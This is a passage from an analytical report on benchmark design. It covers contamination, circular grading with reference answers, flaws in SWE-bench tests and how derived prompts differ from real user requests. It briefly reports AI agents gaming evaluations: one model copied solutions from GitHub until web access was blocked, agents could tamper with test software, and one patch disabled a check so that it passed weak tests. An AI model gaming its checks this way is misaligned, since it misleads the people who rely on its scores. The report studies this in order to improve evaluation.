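Song and colleagues accept that models may not follow the instruction perfectly, but argue that the comparison is still fair because all the systems use the same underlying model. That is reasonable for comparing the AI systems with each other, although one system's prompts could trigger more recall than another's. This argument doesn't apply to their comparison with the original papers. They could test whether the instruction works by comparing outputs written with and without it, and repeat the test on unpublished papers. They suggest unpublished research as a source for future benchmarks.

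### When recall helps and when it hurts

Recall helps most when scoring depends on arbitrary details of the reference answer. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

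Such tasks are common among those that models fail. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. A model that remembers the developers' patch can pass these tests, while a competent programmer who works only from the description may fail.

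Recall can also lower a score. If judges compare the model's story with a nearly identical original, the model can hardly do better than a tie on quality, and it will do worse if they penalise copying. A memorised text also fails any invented requirement that the original fails, such as the one about the health risks of mould. Contamination therefore doesn't always favour the model, so evaluators can't correct for it by simply subtracting a few points.

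### Decontamination

The usual check removes test items that share long n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) with the training data. For a derived item, the check has to cover the reference answer as well as the prompt. It would then reject many published texts and leave mainly obscure ones. Outside evaluators usually can't run it on commercial models because the developers keep the training data secret.

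The check also misses paraphrases. Matton and colleagues point out that renaming a variable changes the text of a program but not what it does. Liang and colleagues note that any correct fix will share some text with the developers' patch, so overlap between the model's output and the reference doesn't alone prove memorisation.

A date cut-off, which allows only references that appeared after the model was trained, avoids the need to search the training data. The relevant date is when the text first became public in any form, which can be hard to establish. PaperOrchestra's literature search has a cut-off of October 2024 for one conference, to match the submission deadline. But one test paper, on a model called GOAL, had been online as a preprint since June 2024, so the date rule alone would not have stopped the search from finding the paper that the system was supposed to write. Cut-offs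 also have to be updated for each new model, and they do not protect against an agent that can search the current web.

Private references are the strongest protection against both memorisation and retrieval. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. However, as Matton and colleagues note, outsiders can't inspect the failures and have to trust the people who run the test. Testing can also end the secrecy, because prompts sent to a commercial model pass through its provider's servers and may end up in later training data. A detailed derived prompt would then reveal most of the private reference too.

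SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified, takes tasks from both public and private projects. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI reports that the best models' success rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Models improved quickly over that period, so the rise is not evidence of contamination, but a score on public tasks can't rule it out. Comparable private tasks would help separate the two explanations. Evaluators who derive prompts from stories or blog posts could use unpublished writing for the same purpose, but they would lose the large, cheap supply of texts that made the method attractive.

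## Using the same reference to grade

Grading is circular when the reference answer y* determines both the prompt and the score. A model can then benefit from the reference without ever having seen it. The outline prompt for the cellar post mentions a dehumidifier at 55%. If the marking scheme awards a point for that figure, the model can earn it by repeating the prompt. With a shorter prompt that omits the figure, a model that recommends 50% loses the point, although its advice may be just as good.

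References enter grading in four main ways:

| Method | What the grader uses | Result | How leaked detail earns credit | How a sound alternative loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | The output and the reference | A number | The output repeats words from the prompt | It makes the same point in other words |
| Judge model | The prompt, the output and the reference | A rating or a preference | The judge sees a match with the reference | The judge treats a difference as a fault |
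| Rubric | The output and a list of points from the reference | The share of points covered | The output restates points from the prompt | Its good points are not on the list |
| Tests | The model's patch and tests written for the reference patch | Pass or fail | The patch uses names or values from the prompt | It works but uses other names or values |

### Word overlap

ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. It divides the length of that series by the number of words in each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions.

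Suppose again that the cellar post is the single line "summer air made the cellar damp", and the prompt is "explain how summer air makes the cellar damp". A model that returned the prompt unchanged would output eight words, five of which match words in the six-word reference, and would score 2 × 5 / (6 + 8), or 0.71. The reply "warm humid weather causes condensation on cold basement walls" contains the same diagnosis but scores 0, because it shares no words with the reference.

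Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed this weakness in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, using ELI5, a set of questions and answers from Reddit. On the validation set, answers that just repeated the question five times scored 20.0 out of 100, more than two published systems that looked up documents, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4. The longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers, yet volunteers preferred these human answers to those from Krishna and colleagues' system by 68% to 14%.

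Some of the system's advantage came from length, because longer outputs tend to score higher. The human answers may also have scored low because Reddit users can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them. But copying succeeded even on ELI5, whose questions were natural prompts, and it would presumably score even higher in derived evaluations, because a prompt written from the reference usually shares more words with it.

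### Judges that see the reference

A judge model can recognise a paraphrase, which ROUGE-L can't. The main argument for showing the judge a reference is that it may be unable to solve the task itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether a reference helps, using 11 open models as judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two outputs. The judges made the same choice as the people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference and explicit instructions on how to use it. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%, so the result depended less on which judge the evaluator used.

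Most of these datasets had no human-written references, so Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, write them. The prompts already existed, so the grading was not circular. Higher agreement is less reassuring in a derived evaluation, because several judges comparing outputs with the cellar post may agree only because they all reward outputs that include the foil test.

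The judge's instructions matter too. In their best method, Shi and colleagues tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This makes sense for a short factual question, but it would penalise a reply about the cellar for adding a sensible suggestion to check the gutters.

Some judges ignore the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and measured whether judges still graded according to the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell by 49.3 points for the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B, an open model, and by 13.8 points for the version that reasons at length before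 answering.

A judge that follows the reference closely is more predictable, but any mistake in the reference carries over to its scores. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports a related problem with judges that write their own answer first and use it as the reference. This improved their grading when their answer was right but made it worse when their answer was wrong, because they penalised correct outputs.

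### A rubric for the cellar post

A rubric divides the reference into points that a judge can check separately. Suppose an evaluator takes eight points from the homeowner's post and uses them to grade two new posts. The first, written from the topic prompt, correctly gives condensation as the cause and recommends several sensible measures, some of which differ from the homeowner's. The second, written from the detailed outline, follows it faithfully. A specialist in damp considers the advice in both posts equally good.

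| Point on the rubric | Post from the topic prompt | Post from the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Summer air condenses on cold walls | 1 | 1 |
| Tape foil to the wall for two days | 0 (suggests clear plastic) | 1 |
| Keep the window shut on hot days | 1 | 1 |
| Air the cellar on cool nights | 0 (suggests airing whenever the outdoor air is drier) | 1 |
| Run a dehumidifier at 55% | 0 (suggests 50%) | 1 |
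| Avoid sealing paint | 0 (suggests an independent survey before any waterproofing) | 1 |
| Mention the £4,000 quote | 0 | 1 |
| End with a joke about plum jam | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2 out of 8** | **8 out of 8** |

The detailed prompt raises the score from 25% to 100% without improving the advice. With a more lenient judge, who might accept the plastic, the drier air and the 50% setting, the first post would get 5 out of 8 and still lose points for the paint, the quote and the joke. The outline would get full marks if it were pasted in as an answer.

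Leaked points also hide differences between models. Suppose a rubric has K points and the prompt gives away L of them. If a model includes all the leaked points and covers each of the others with probability p, its expected score is

L/K + (1 − L/K) × p

If the prompt leaks none of the points, a model with p = 0.25 scores 25% and a model with p = 0.5 scores 50%. If it leaks half of them, the models score 62.5% and 75%, so the weaker model gains more from the leak. If it leaks all of them, both score 100%, and the evaluator can no longer tell which model knows more about damp.

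### Questions and rubrics from published surveys

Several benchmarks for research agents use this design on a large scale. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to turn sections of survey articles into 21,400 questions and about 160,000 rubric items. The model wrote each question together with a reference answer, then derived some rubric items from both and others from the question alone. About 61% of the final items came from the reference answer.

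One question asks how the frequency of terms in training data affects a model's numerical reasoning. One rubric item checks whether the response discusses the correlation between the two, which the question already suggests. Another requires the "performance gap" concept from a particular 2022 paper, which the question doesn't mention. A response that explained the effect well using other studies would not satisfy that item. The best system covered 75% of the rubric content overall but fully satisfied fewer than 11% of the items that required citations.

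Yifei and colleagues had 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, check samples of the questions and rubrics. The annotators judged that leaving out a rubric item would make an answer worse in 69% to 74% of cases, depending on the type of rubric, so more than a quarter of the items were unimportant or faulty. Items written from the question alone were about as important as those based on the surveys, but they more often had problems such as references to papers that don't exist. The surveys seem to have made the rubrics more accurate but not much more relevant.

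The rubrics also helped slightly with grading. Experts agreed with each other on which of two answers was better 84% of the time. GPT-based judges agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one.

*ReportBench* uses the bibliography of the survey behind each prompt as its grading key. Li and colleagues report that 38.5% of the sources cited by OpenAI's Deep Research agent were in these bibliographies. They use this figure to measure relevance, so a useful paper that the survey left out counts as irrelevant. The agent found only 3.3% of the papers in the bibliographies, but it cited about 10 sources per report, while the surveys cited 153 on average. Even if all 10 had matched, it would have found only about 6.5%. Li and colleagues therefore treat this second measure as less important.

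A detailed *ReportBench* prompt can also make the key easier to match. If it names five models to analyse, an agent can look up the papers that introduced them, which the survey very likely cites. Li and colleagues report averages over all 100 prompts, so their main results don't show how much such details help. An agent that finds the survey has the entire key. Some models did find it despite the cutoff date, so Li and colleagues added an instruction not to cite the source survey. An agent could follow that instruction and still copy the survey's bibliography.

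*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) takes both its questions and its rubrics from trees of related facts that a program built from Wikipedia. It has 144 questions and 44,102 rubric items, about 306 per question, and the best of 16 agents achieved 57.04% coverage. With so many items, one arbitrary detail hardly affects the score, but a large rubric can't correct for a bias that its items share. They all reflect how Wikipedia's editors divided up the subject, so a sound report with a different emphasis could miss dozens of them.

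*ResearchRubrics* (2025) raises a concern about circularity in benchmarks whose metrics depend on model-written reference reports. It pairs its prompts with expert-written rubrics instead. An expert can include points that a report omitted and leave out its incidental details, but hiring experts costs far more than extracting points automatically.

### Tests written for one patch

Code can be graded with pass-or-fail tests, but those tests can still depend on the reference solution. In SWE-bench, they come from the same pull request as the reference patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) points out that developers write such tests to check a specific change, so the tests can be too strict for judging other solutions.

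One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' solution includes a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. OpenAI found that many valid patches fail with an import error because the task description never mentions this function. In another task, the developers fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

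The tests can also be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined patches from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. Running all the project's tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. The researchers then used a model to generate tests that would expose differences from the reference patch, and found some in 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimated that wrong patches raised the agents' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

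For example, a function in the algebra library SymPy wrongly reported that a point had imaginary coordinates when one setting was off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. One agent instead disabled the check whenever that setting was off, which removed the error message but also let invalid points through. This patch passed the original tests.

Most of the inspected differences were not clear errors, so an evaluator can't require a patch to behave exactly like the reference. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a model write stronger tests with the reference patch in view. Some of the new tests required incidental details, such as the wording of an error message, so the team had the model make them more general. The final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 19.78%. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth, with its score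 dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

This 19.78% depends on whether the stronger tests accept every correct alternative. In one example, the reference patch converts a database password to text, and twenty-five patches fail a new test that checks whether they can handle a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues reasonably count this as an error, because the program would crash. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so someone writing tests without the reference patch might not have thought to check for them.

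### Requirements in SWE-Bench Pro

Strict tests can be made fair by telling the model what they require. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds a list of requirements to each problem statement and, where necessary, an interface. The requirements describe the expected behaviour, such as the route names of a web service, and the interface specifies the classes and functions that the tests will call. People wrote the requirements and interfaces using the tests and the reference patch, aiming to describe what the code should do without prescribing how.

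A function name such as "get_annotation" reveals little about a program's design, but a full list of routes and their behaviour can determine much of it. A higher pass rate after adding such details could mean that the grading had become fairer, the task had become easier, or both. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation measures how well a model implements a detailed specification, not how well it resolves ambiguity. They think a version without the requirements could be interesting.

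The requirements still left many gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading prompts and tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

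### The V2 audit

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues published a revised set. They reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions give away details of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
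| The tests are inadequate | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers who revised the instructions followed the rule that instructions must describe any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. For example, one task was to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the original instructions implied using its folder name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The revised instructions tell the agent to remove the extension. No agent had solved the task before this repair, and all five systems in a later comparison did.

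A task from the encrypted email program Tutanota had the opposite problem, because its instructions named the exact block of code to change. The revised version describes only which errors the program should report. When a test depended on how the developers happened to write their patch, the team removed the task, because explaining the test would have given away the solution.

Missing requirements affected 141 tasks, while leaked solutions affected only 22 (3% of the original set). The 3% probably underestimates answer leakage as the term is used for derived prompts, because Dan and colleagues don't count a behaviour as leaked if a test checks it, even if no user would have known to ask for it. Most of the 119 repairs for missing requirements added something the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or a function signature. These repairs made the grading fairer by putting more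 information from the reference into the prompt.

The team also stopped agents from using the web while solving a task. Before this, one model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark now grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the software that runs the tests.

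On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Some of the improvement on the original benchmark comes from better grading. For instance, the old grading software failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and another model because they had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. High scores on V2 are good evidence that these systems can implement a detailed specification, although the models may have seen the public fixes in training.

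A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, checked the revised instructions by writing a solution from them. The team kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check shows whether the instructions contain enough information for a competent programmer to pass, but not whether they contain too much, since an engineer given the entire reference patch as instructions would also pass.

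## How derived prompts differ from real requests

A prompt can give a programmer enough information to pass the tests, as those in SWE-Bench Pro V2 do, even if no user would send it. For example, few people with a wet cellar would ask for a 300-word first-person post that ends with a joke about jam.

### Askers who don't need the answer

The 2020 paper by de Vries and colleagues examines benchmarks for systems that people operate in ordinary language, such as voice assistants and tools that answer questions about a database. It describes five ways these benchmarks depart from real use. Some use computer-generated language, and some set artificial tasks, such as guessing games. Others collect questions from people who would never use the system, give the askers a script or text that shapes their wording, or allow only one question at a time. A derived prompt usually has two of these problems,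 because its writer doesn't need an answer and works from an existing one, which can shape the wording.

The questions in Spider, a benchmark for database tools, came from 11 computer science students who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They had to write 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, covering a range of SQL patterns. They had no interest in the data itself, and some of their questions read like translated queries. One asks for the customers "who bought product 'food' at least once", which is closer to the structure of the table than to how a shopkeeper talks.

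VQA, a set of more than 750,000 questions about photographs, was partly meant to help blind people. But the questions came from sighted crowd workers, who could see the answers as they wrote. They were told to "stump this smart robot" by asking something that any person looking at the picture could easily answer. For a later project, VizWiz, blind people photographed things around them and asked what they wanted to know. Their questions were more conversational and sometimes incomplete. Almost all began with "what", and 21% required the system to read text. Models built for VQA did poorly on these questions, especially those that required reading. But many of the photographs were blurred or missed their subject, so the wording of the questions explains only part of the difficulty.

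MultiWOZ shows how a script can shape the wording of a request. Crowd workers played customers making reservations and followed scripts. One script said that the restaurant "should serve chinese food and should be in the south", and a worker typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." De Vries and colleagues point out that most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The scripts also limited what could happen in a conversation. If the first hotel request failed, the script supplied an alternative that worked, so no customer had to search a third time.

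The influence of existing answers on prompts can pass from one dataset to the next. CoSQL asked people to explore a database in conversation but gave them prompts based on Spider's queries, and many of their questions stayed close to those prompts.

These examples are good evidence that the askers' situation affects what they ask, but they don't measure how much it affects scores. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark often has several of these faults, which are hard to separate. Measuring the effect requires real requests and a way to change the request without changing the task.

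### What programmers type to a coding agent

Records of real coding requests are now available in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions between developers and AI coding agents from public projects whose developers chose to log them. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier version of this collection with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They took the first request from each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. Other models had written 542 of them, mostly plans that the coding agent Claude Code had drafted, and software tools had inserted text into another 273. Removing these and 56 unusable requests left 718.

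GPT-5.4 then categorized the information in these 718 requests and in 1,229 benchmark problems. The table shows the percentage of requests and of problems that contained each kind of information.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | |
| What is going wrong | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| What should happen instead | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9 | 66.9 |
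| Software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Anything else, such as links | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| **New features** | | |
| What to add | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Why the user wants it | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| Anything else | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Eighty-eight percent of the real requests contained only a statement of the problem, with or without some miscellaneous context, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. About 87% of the real requests were casual in style, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

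The gap of 88% to 7% reflects a different audience and, for some tasks, details from the solution, so it is not a pure comparison of natural and derived prompts. Most SWE-bench issues are real requests, but people wrote them for volunteers who might never reply to a vague report, whereas a developer using an agent can type one line and see what happens. SWE-Bench Pro is closer to a derived benchmark because of its added requirements, which Kim and colleagues merged into the problem descriptions.

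### The same task with less information

To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues made several versions of the same task, changing the request but keeping the code, reference patch and tests. They did this in four steps:

1. Find problems that contain every category of information in the table. There were 302, and adding environment details to another 101 bug reports brought the total to 403.
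2. Divide each problem's text among the categories without rewriting it.
3. Have GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in a casual style, keeping code, error messages and file paths unchanged.
4. Check the results with a second model, whose judgements they had compared with people's, and discard the faulty ones.

This left 381 groups of prompts, called task families. The main experiment used one short prompt from each family, containing either the problem statement alone or the statement with miscellaneous context. Seven models each attempted every task three times with the original description and three times with the short prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the change in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

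| Model | Original | Short prompt | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
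| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models solved fewer tasks, and their scores fell by an average of 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Its margin over Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), so the change in ranking is probably not just noise. The strongest current systems weren't tested, and they may be better or worse at filling in missing details.

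Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models on versions that differed in only one respect. Changing the style while keeping all the information made no difference on average for bug fixes, and lowered scores by 1.8 points for new features. None of the eight comparisons was significant, but each had fewer than 200 tasks, so an effect of a few points could have gone undetected.

Leaving out information had a larger effect, but only for certain kinds of information. Removing the miscellaneous context, the environment details and the steps to reproduce a bug lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the expected behavior lowered them by another 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. For new features, removing the user's reason lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

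The 8-point loss probably has two causes. A model that doesn't know the intended behaviour may write a worse fix. It may also write a sensible fix that fails because the tests check for behaviour the prompt no longer mentions. For the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the missing text can include the added requirements. The success rate counts both failures the same way, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss a user would notice.

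### Realistic prompts written by a model

The short prompts in *RealSWE* still differ from real requests. GPT-5.4 wrote them from formal reports and gave every prompt the style most common in real requests. All of them are therefore casual, confident and phrased as orders, although only 51% of the real requests contained an order. The main experiment has no prompts like those from the 12% of users who gave more information. When a SWE-Bench Pro task came with a list of function names and inputs, the model still received that list as a separate document.

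The content also still comes from someone who had studied the problem. One short prompt contains only a problem statement, but it gives the cause. It begins "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing." A user who had just seen the warning might paste it in and ask what was wrong. Human judges confirmed that the rewrites were more casual than the formal versions, but they were not asked to tell the rewrites from real requests.

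*Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) has a similar aim and uses patterns in developers' real conversations with agents to turn benchmark issues into chat-style requests. As Kim and colleagues point out, its rewrites change several things at once, so a fall in the score could come from missing information, informal wording or both. Separating the two effects requires a version that keeps all the information but uses informal wording, which *RealSWE* includes. The *RealSWE* results suggest that missing information matters more, but they come from different rewrites and may not apply to *Saving SWE-Bench*.

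### Questions about documents, and stories

Outside coding, the closest comparisons come from systems that search a set of documents and have a model answer from the results. Developers often test these systems with questions a model generated from those documents.

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared real and generated questions for two chatbots at the software company Pega. They used 94 questions that people had asked one chatbot and 99 that people had asked the other, along with 100 generated questions about each chatbot's documents. The generated questions were more specific and technical, and the systems scored higher on them. The top search result usually contained enough information to answer a generated question, but often not enough to answer a real one.

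Van Elburg and colleagues found that generated and real questions produced much the same ranking of four search settings, but often different rankings of language models. Generated questions could therefore help a team choose how many passages to retrieve but lead it to choose the wrong model. The real questions were an imperfect standard, because an expert had removed irrelevant ones and created the reference answers by editing the chatbot's replies.

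Students' questions to a university information system differed from generated ones in subject as well as wording. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students said they had recently needed to ask. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. No single page answered about half of the students' questions, often because the answer depended on current timetables or the student's own circumstances. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the rest.

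The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions but only 53% to 55% of the students' answerable questions. Returning the five most popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. Adding keyword matching to the search improved results on the generated questions but not on the students'. The difference on the students' questions was only three out of 165, so concluding that the advantage disappeared is safer than describing the ranking as reversed, as Kucia and Gawlik do. The students' questions came from a survey, not from logs, and people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot.

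Derived questions can also make a system look worse. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examined how often a search needs a language model to expand the query first. It compared 1,000 logged searches of the Danish national encyclopedia with three sets of 1,000 queries derived from its articles. The logged searches were often just a topic, such as "human anatomy", which simple keyword matching handles well. A method that combined keywords with similarity of meaning found something for 72.2% of the logged searches, and a language model's help raised this to 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 points. On derived queries in keyword style, the gain was 32.9 points.

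Hussain and Nielbo put the contrast more strongly, saying that over 90% of the derived queries implied a need for a model's help, compared with 27.8% of real ones. The two figures seem to use different criteria. The 27.8% is the share of real searches for which the simpler method found nothing. Judging by their other results, that share would be about 40% for the keyword-style derived queries. The derived queries still exaggerated the need for a model, but by much less than the gap between the two reported figures.

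For stories, essays and advice posts, nobody appears to have compared a model's scores on derived prompts with its scores on logged requests. But studies of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, show what people ask for. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) finds that users revise their story requests and return to them repeatedly, while story benchmarks mostly use short, fixed prompts such as film synopses.

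Real story requests can be long and detailed. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), one user asked for many versions of a time-travel story and supplied the characters' names and histories, the main events, and small moments such as buying a scarf at a market. The model used almost all of it. A prompt derived from a finished story is therefore not unrealistic just because it has this much detail. But this user chose the details before the story existed, so an evaluator who derives an outline from a finished story would have to show that it contains the kind of details users choose.

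### Logged requests as a standard of realism

Logs depend on who uses a product and what they use it for. The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes it. Sessions in which the developer abandoned all the output are often missing, because the tool saves a session only when the developer commits code.

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools and found that first messages averaged about 31 words. The 718 requests in *RealSWE* averaged 1,427 characters, equivalent to well over 200 words of ordinary English, although pasted code and error messages may account for much of that length. Prompts shortened to match one of these collections would be unrealistic for the other.

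The tasks also differed. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro but only 44.8% of the messages in JetBrains sessions with at least three messages. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change or run something. Slinko and colleagues found a different mix again in each of three public collections, including *SWE-chat*. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone and that benchmark creators should say which users their benchmark represents.

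Logs also go out of date. People adjust their language to the listener, as de Vries and colleagues note, so requests to an older model may reflect what users thought it could handle. Someone who learned to spell everything out for a weak model might write much shorter prompts for a stronger one.

### Testing a well-instructed model

One defense of detailed prompts is that they test what a model can do with good instructions. Kucia and Gawlik defend their generated questions this way, as a useful check of whether a system can find material anywhere in its collection. The coding results also support this defense. Adding only a statement of what should happen instead of the bug recovered about 8 points. Users could write that statement themselves, so a score on the fuller prompt is relevant to anyone willing to do so.

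Detailed prompts are also becoming normal in real use. Another model wrote about a third of the 1,589 first requests that *RealSWE* started with, and most of the model-written requests were plans. When one agent plans and another carries out the plan, the second agent receives a long, formal prompt. But these plans are written before the code, so they can contain mistakes that a prompt derived from a finished patch would not.

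This defence covers specification information but not solution information, such as the cause of the damp cellar. Even where it applies, a detailed prompt doesn't test how well a model works out what someone wants from a short message. Evaluators also can't assume that performance in real use is always a little worse than the detailed score, since the encyclopedia's simple search did better on real queries.

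### Follow-up messages

Users who leave something out can add it later. Of the JetBrains sessions, 50.9% contained a single message and 33% contained at least three. In the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Users probably supplied some of the information missing from the first requests in *RealSWE* in later messages, so the 6.4-point fall may overstate how often they end up without a working solution. It also doesn't include the time they spend getting a solution that works.

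Users also send messages that depend on earlier ones, and a benchmark of separate prompts has no messages of this kind. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which a customer asked for the largest disk of a certain type under $40,000, then typed "The largest under $50 000?" In another study, 36% of questions to a database made sense only in context.

Splitting a prompt into several messages reproduces only part of a real exchange with a user. Slinko and colleagues divided 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each, without adding or removing requirements. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but their success rates did not consistently rise or fall. The messages were fixed in advance, so an agent that misunderstood the first one still received the second, whereas a real user would have stopped to correct it.

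## Comparing human and model outputs under a derived prompt

Comparing the homeowner's cellar post with a model's mixes two differences, one between a person and a model, and one between choosing what to write and following someone else's instructions. The homeowner had no prompt and wrote for her neighbours about her own cellar, while the model worked from a description of her post. If judges prefer her post, that therefore doesn't establish that people write better advice than models.

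### Splitting the gap

A new human writer can separate the two. Suppose someone who has never seen the homeowner's post writes one from the same derived prompt, x̂. Call that person's text H(x̂) and the model's text M(x̂). Q is the score that judges give a text, and E is the average over all the items in the evaluation. Then

E[Q(M(x̂)) − Q(y*)] = E[Q(M(x̂)) − Q(H(x̂))] + E[Q(H(x̂)) − Q(y*)]

This decomposition is original to this report. It needs no assumptions, because the right-hand side only subtracts the new writer's average score and adds it back.

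The left-hand side is the reported gap between the model and the original. The right-hand side splits that gap into a same-prompt gap, between the model and the new writer, and a reference gap, between the new writer and the original.

In an invented example, the model averages 62 points, the new writers 60 and the original answers 75. The equation becomes −13 = +2 − 15. An evaluator who compares the model only with the originals will report that it is 13 points worse than people, although it scored 2 points higher than the people who had the same task. The error can also go the other way. If the original answers average 50 because the prompts ask for things those answers don't contain, and the new writers average 70, the model scores 12 points above the originals but 8 below the new writers (+12 = −8 + 20).

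The relevant gap depends on the claim. A magazine editor who wants to know whether a model's stories are as good as the ones in the magazine needs the reported gap. Someone who claims that models write better or worse than people given the same task needs the same-prompt gap. For that claim, the whole reference gap is bias.

The split also depends on who the new writers are. If professionals would have scored 72 in the first example, the same −13 splits into −10 and −3. The equation works for average scores but not for win rates, because how often the model beats the originals can't be calculated from how often it beats new writers and how often new writers beat the originals.

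Even when humans and a model respond to the same derived prompts, the gap measured between them applies only to derived prompts. In the translation parity dispute, the human translators worked from the same Chinese text as the machine, but the tie still depended on Chinese sentences that had been translated from English.

### What favours each side

Five differences between the original's circumstances and the model's can affect the reported gap:

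| Difference | Side it usually favours | In the cellar example |
|---|---|---|
| The original fits the prompt by construction | Original | The prompt asks for a joke about jam because the post ends with one |
| The original's author saw neither the prompt nor the judging criteria | Model | The prompt asks about health risks, which the homeowner had no reason to cover |
| Evaluators pick originals for their excellence | Original | The post is in the test because it was the best of a hundred |
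| The model receives the human's idea | Model | The summary gives the cause of the damp |
| The model has to match the original's length | Usually the original | The homeowner had 300 words' worth to say, and the model has to fill 300 words |

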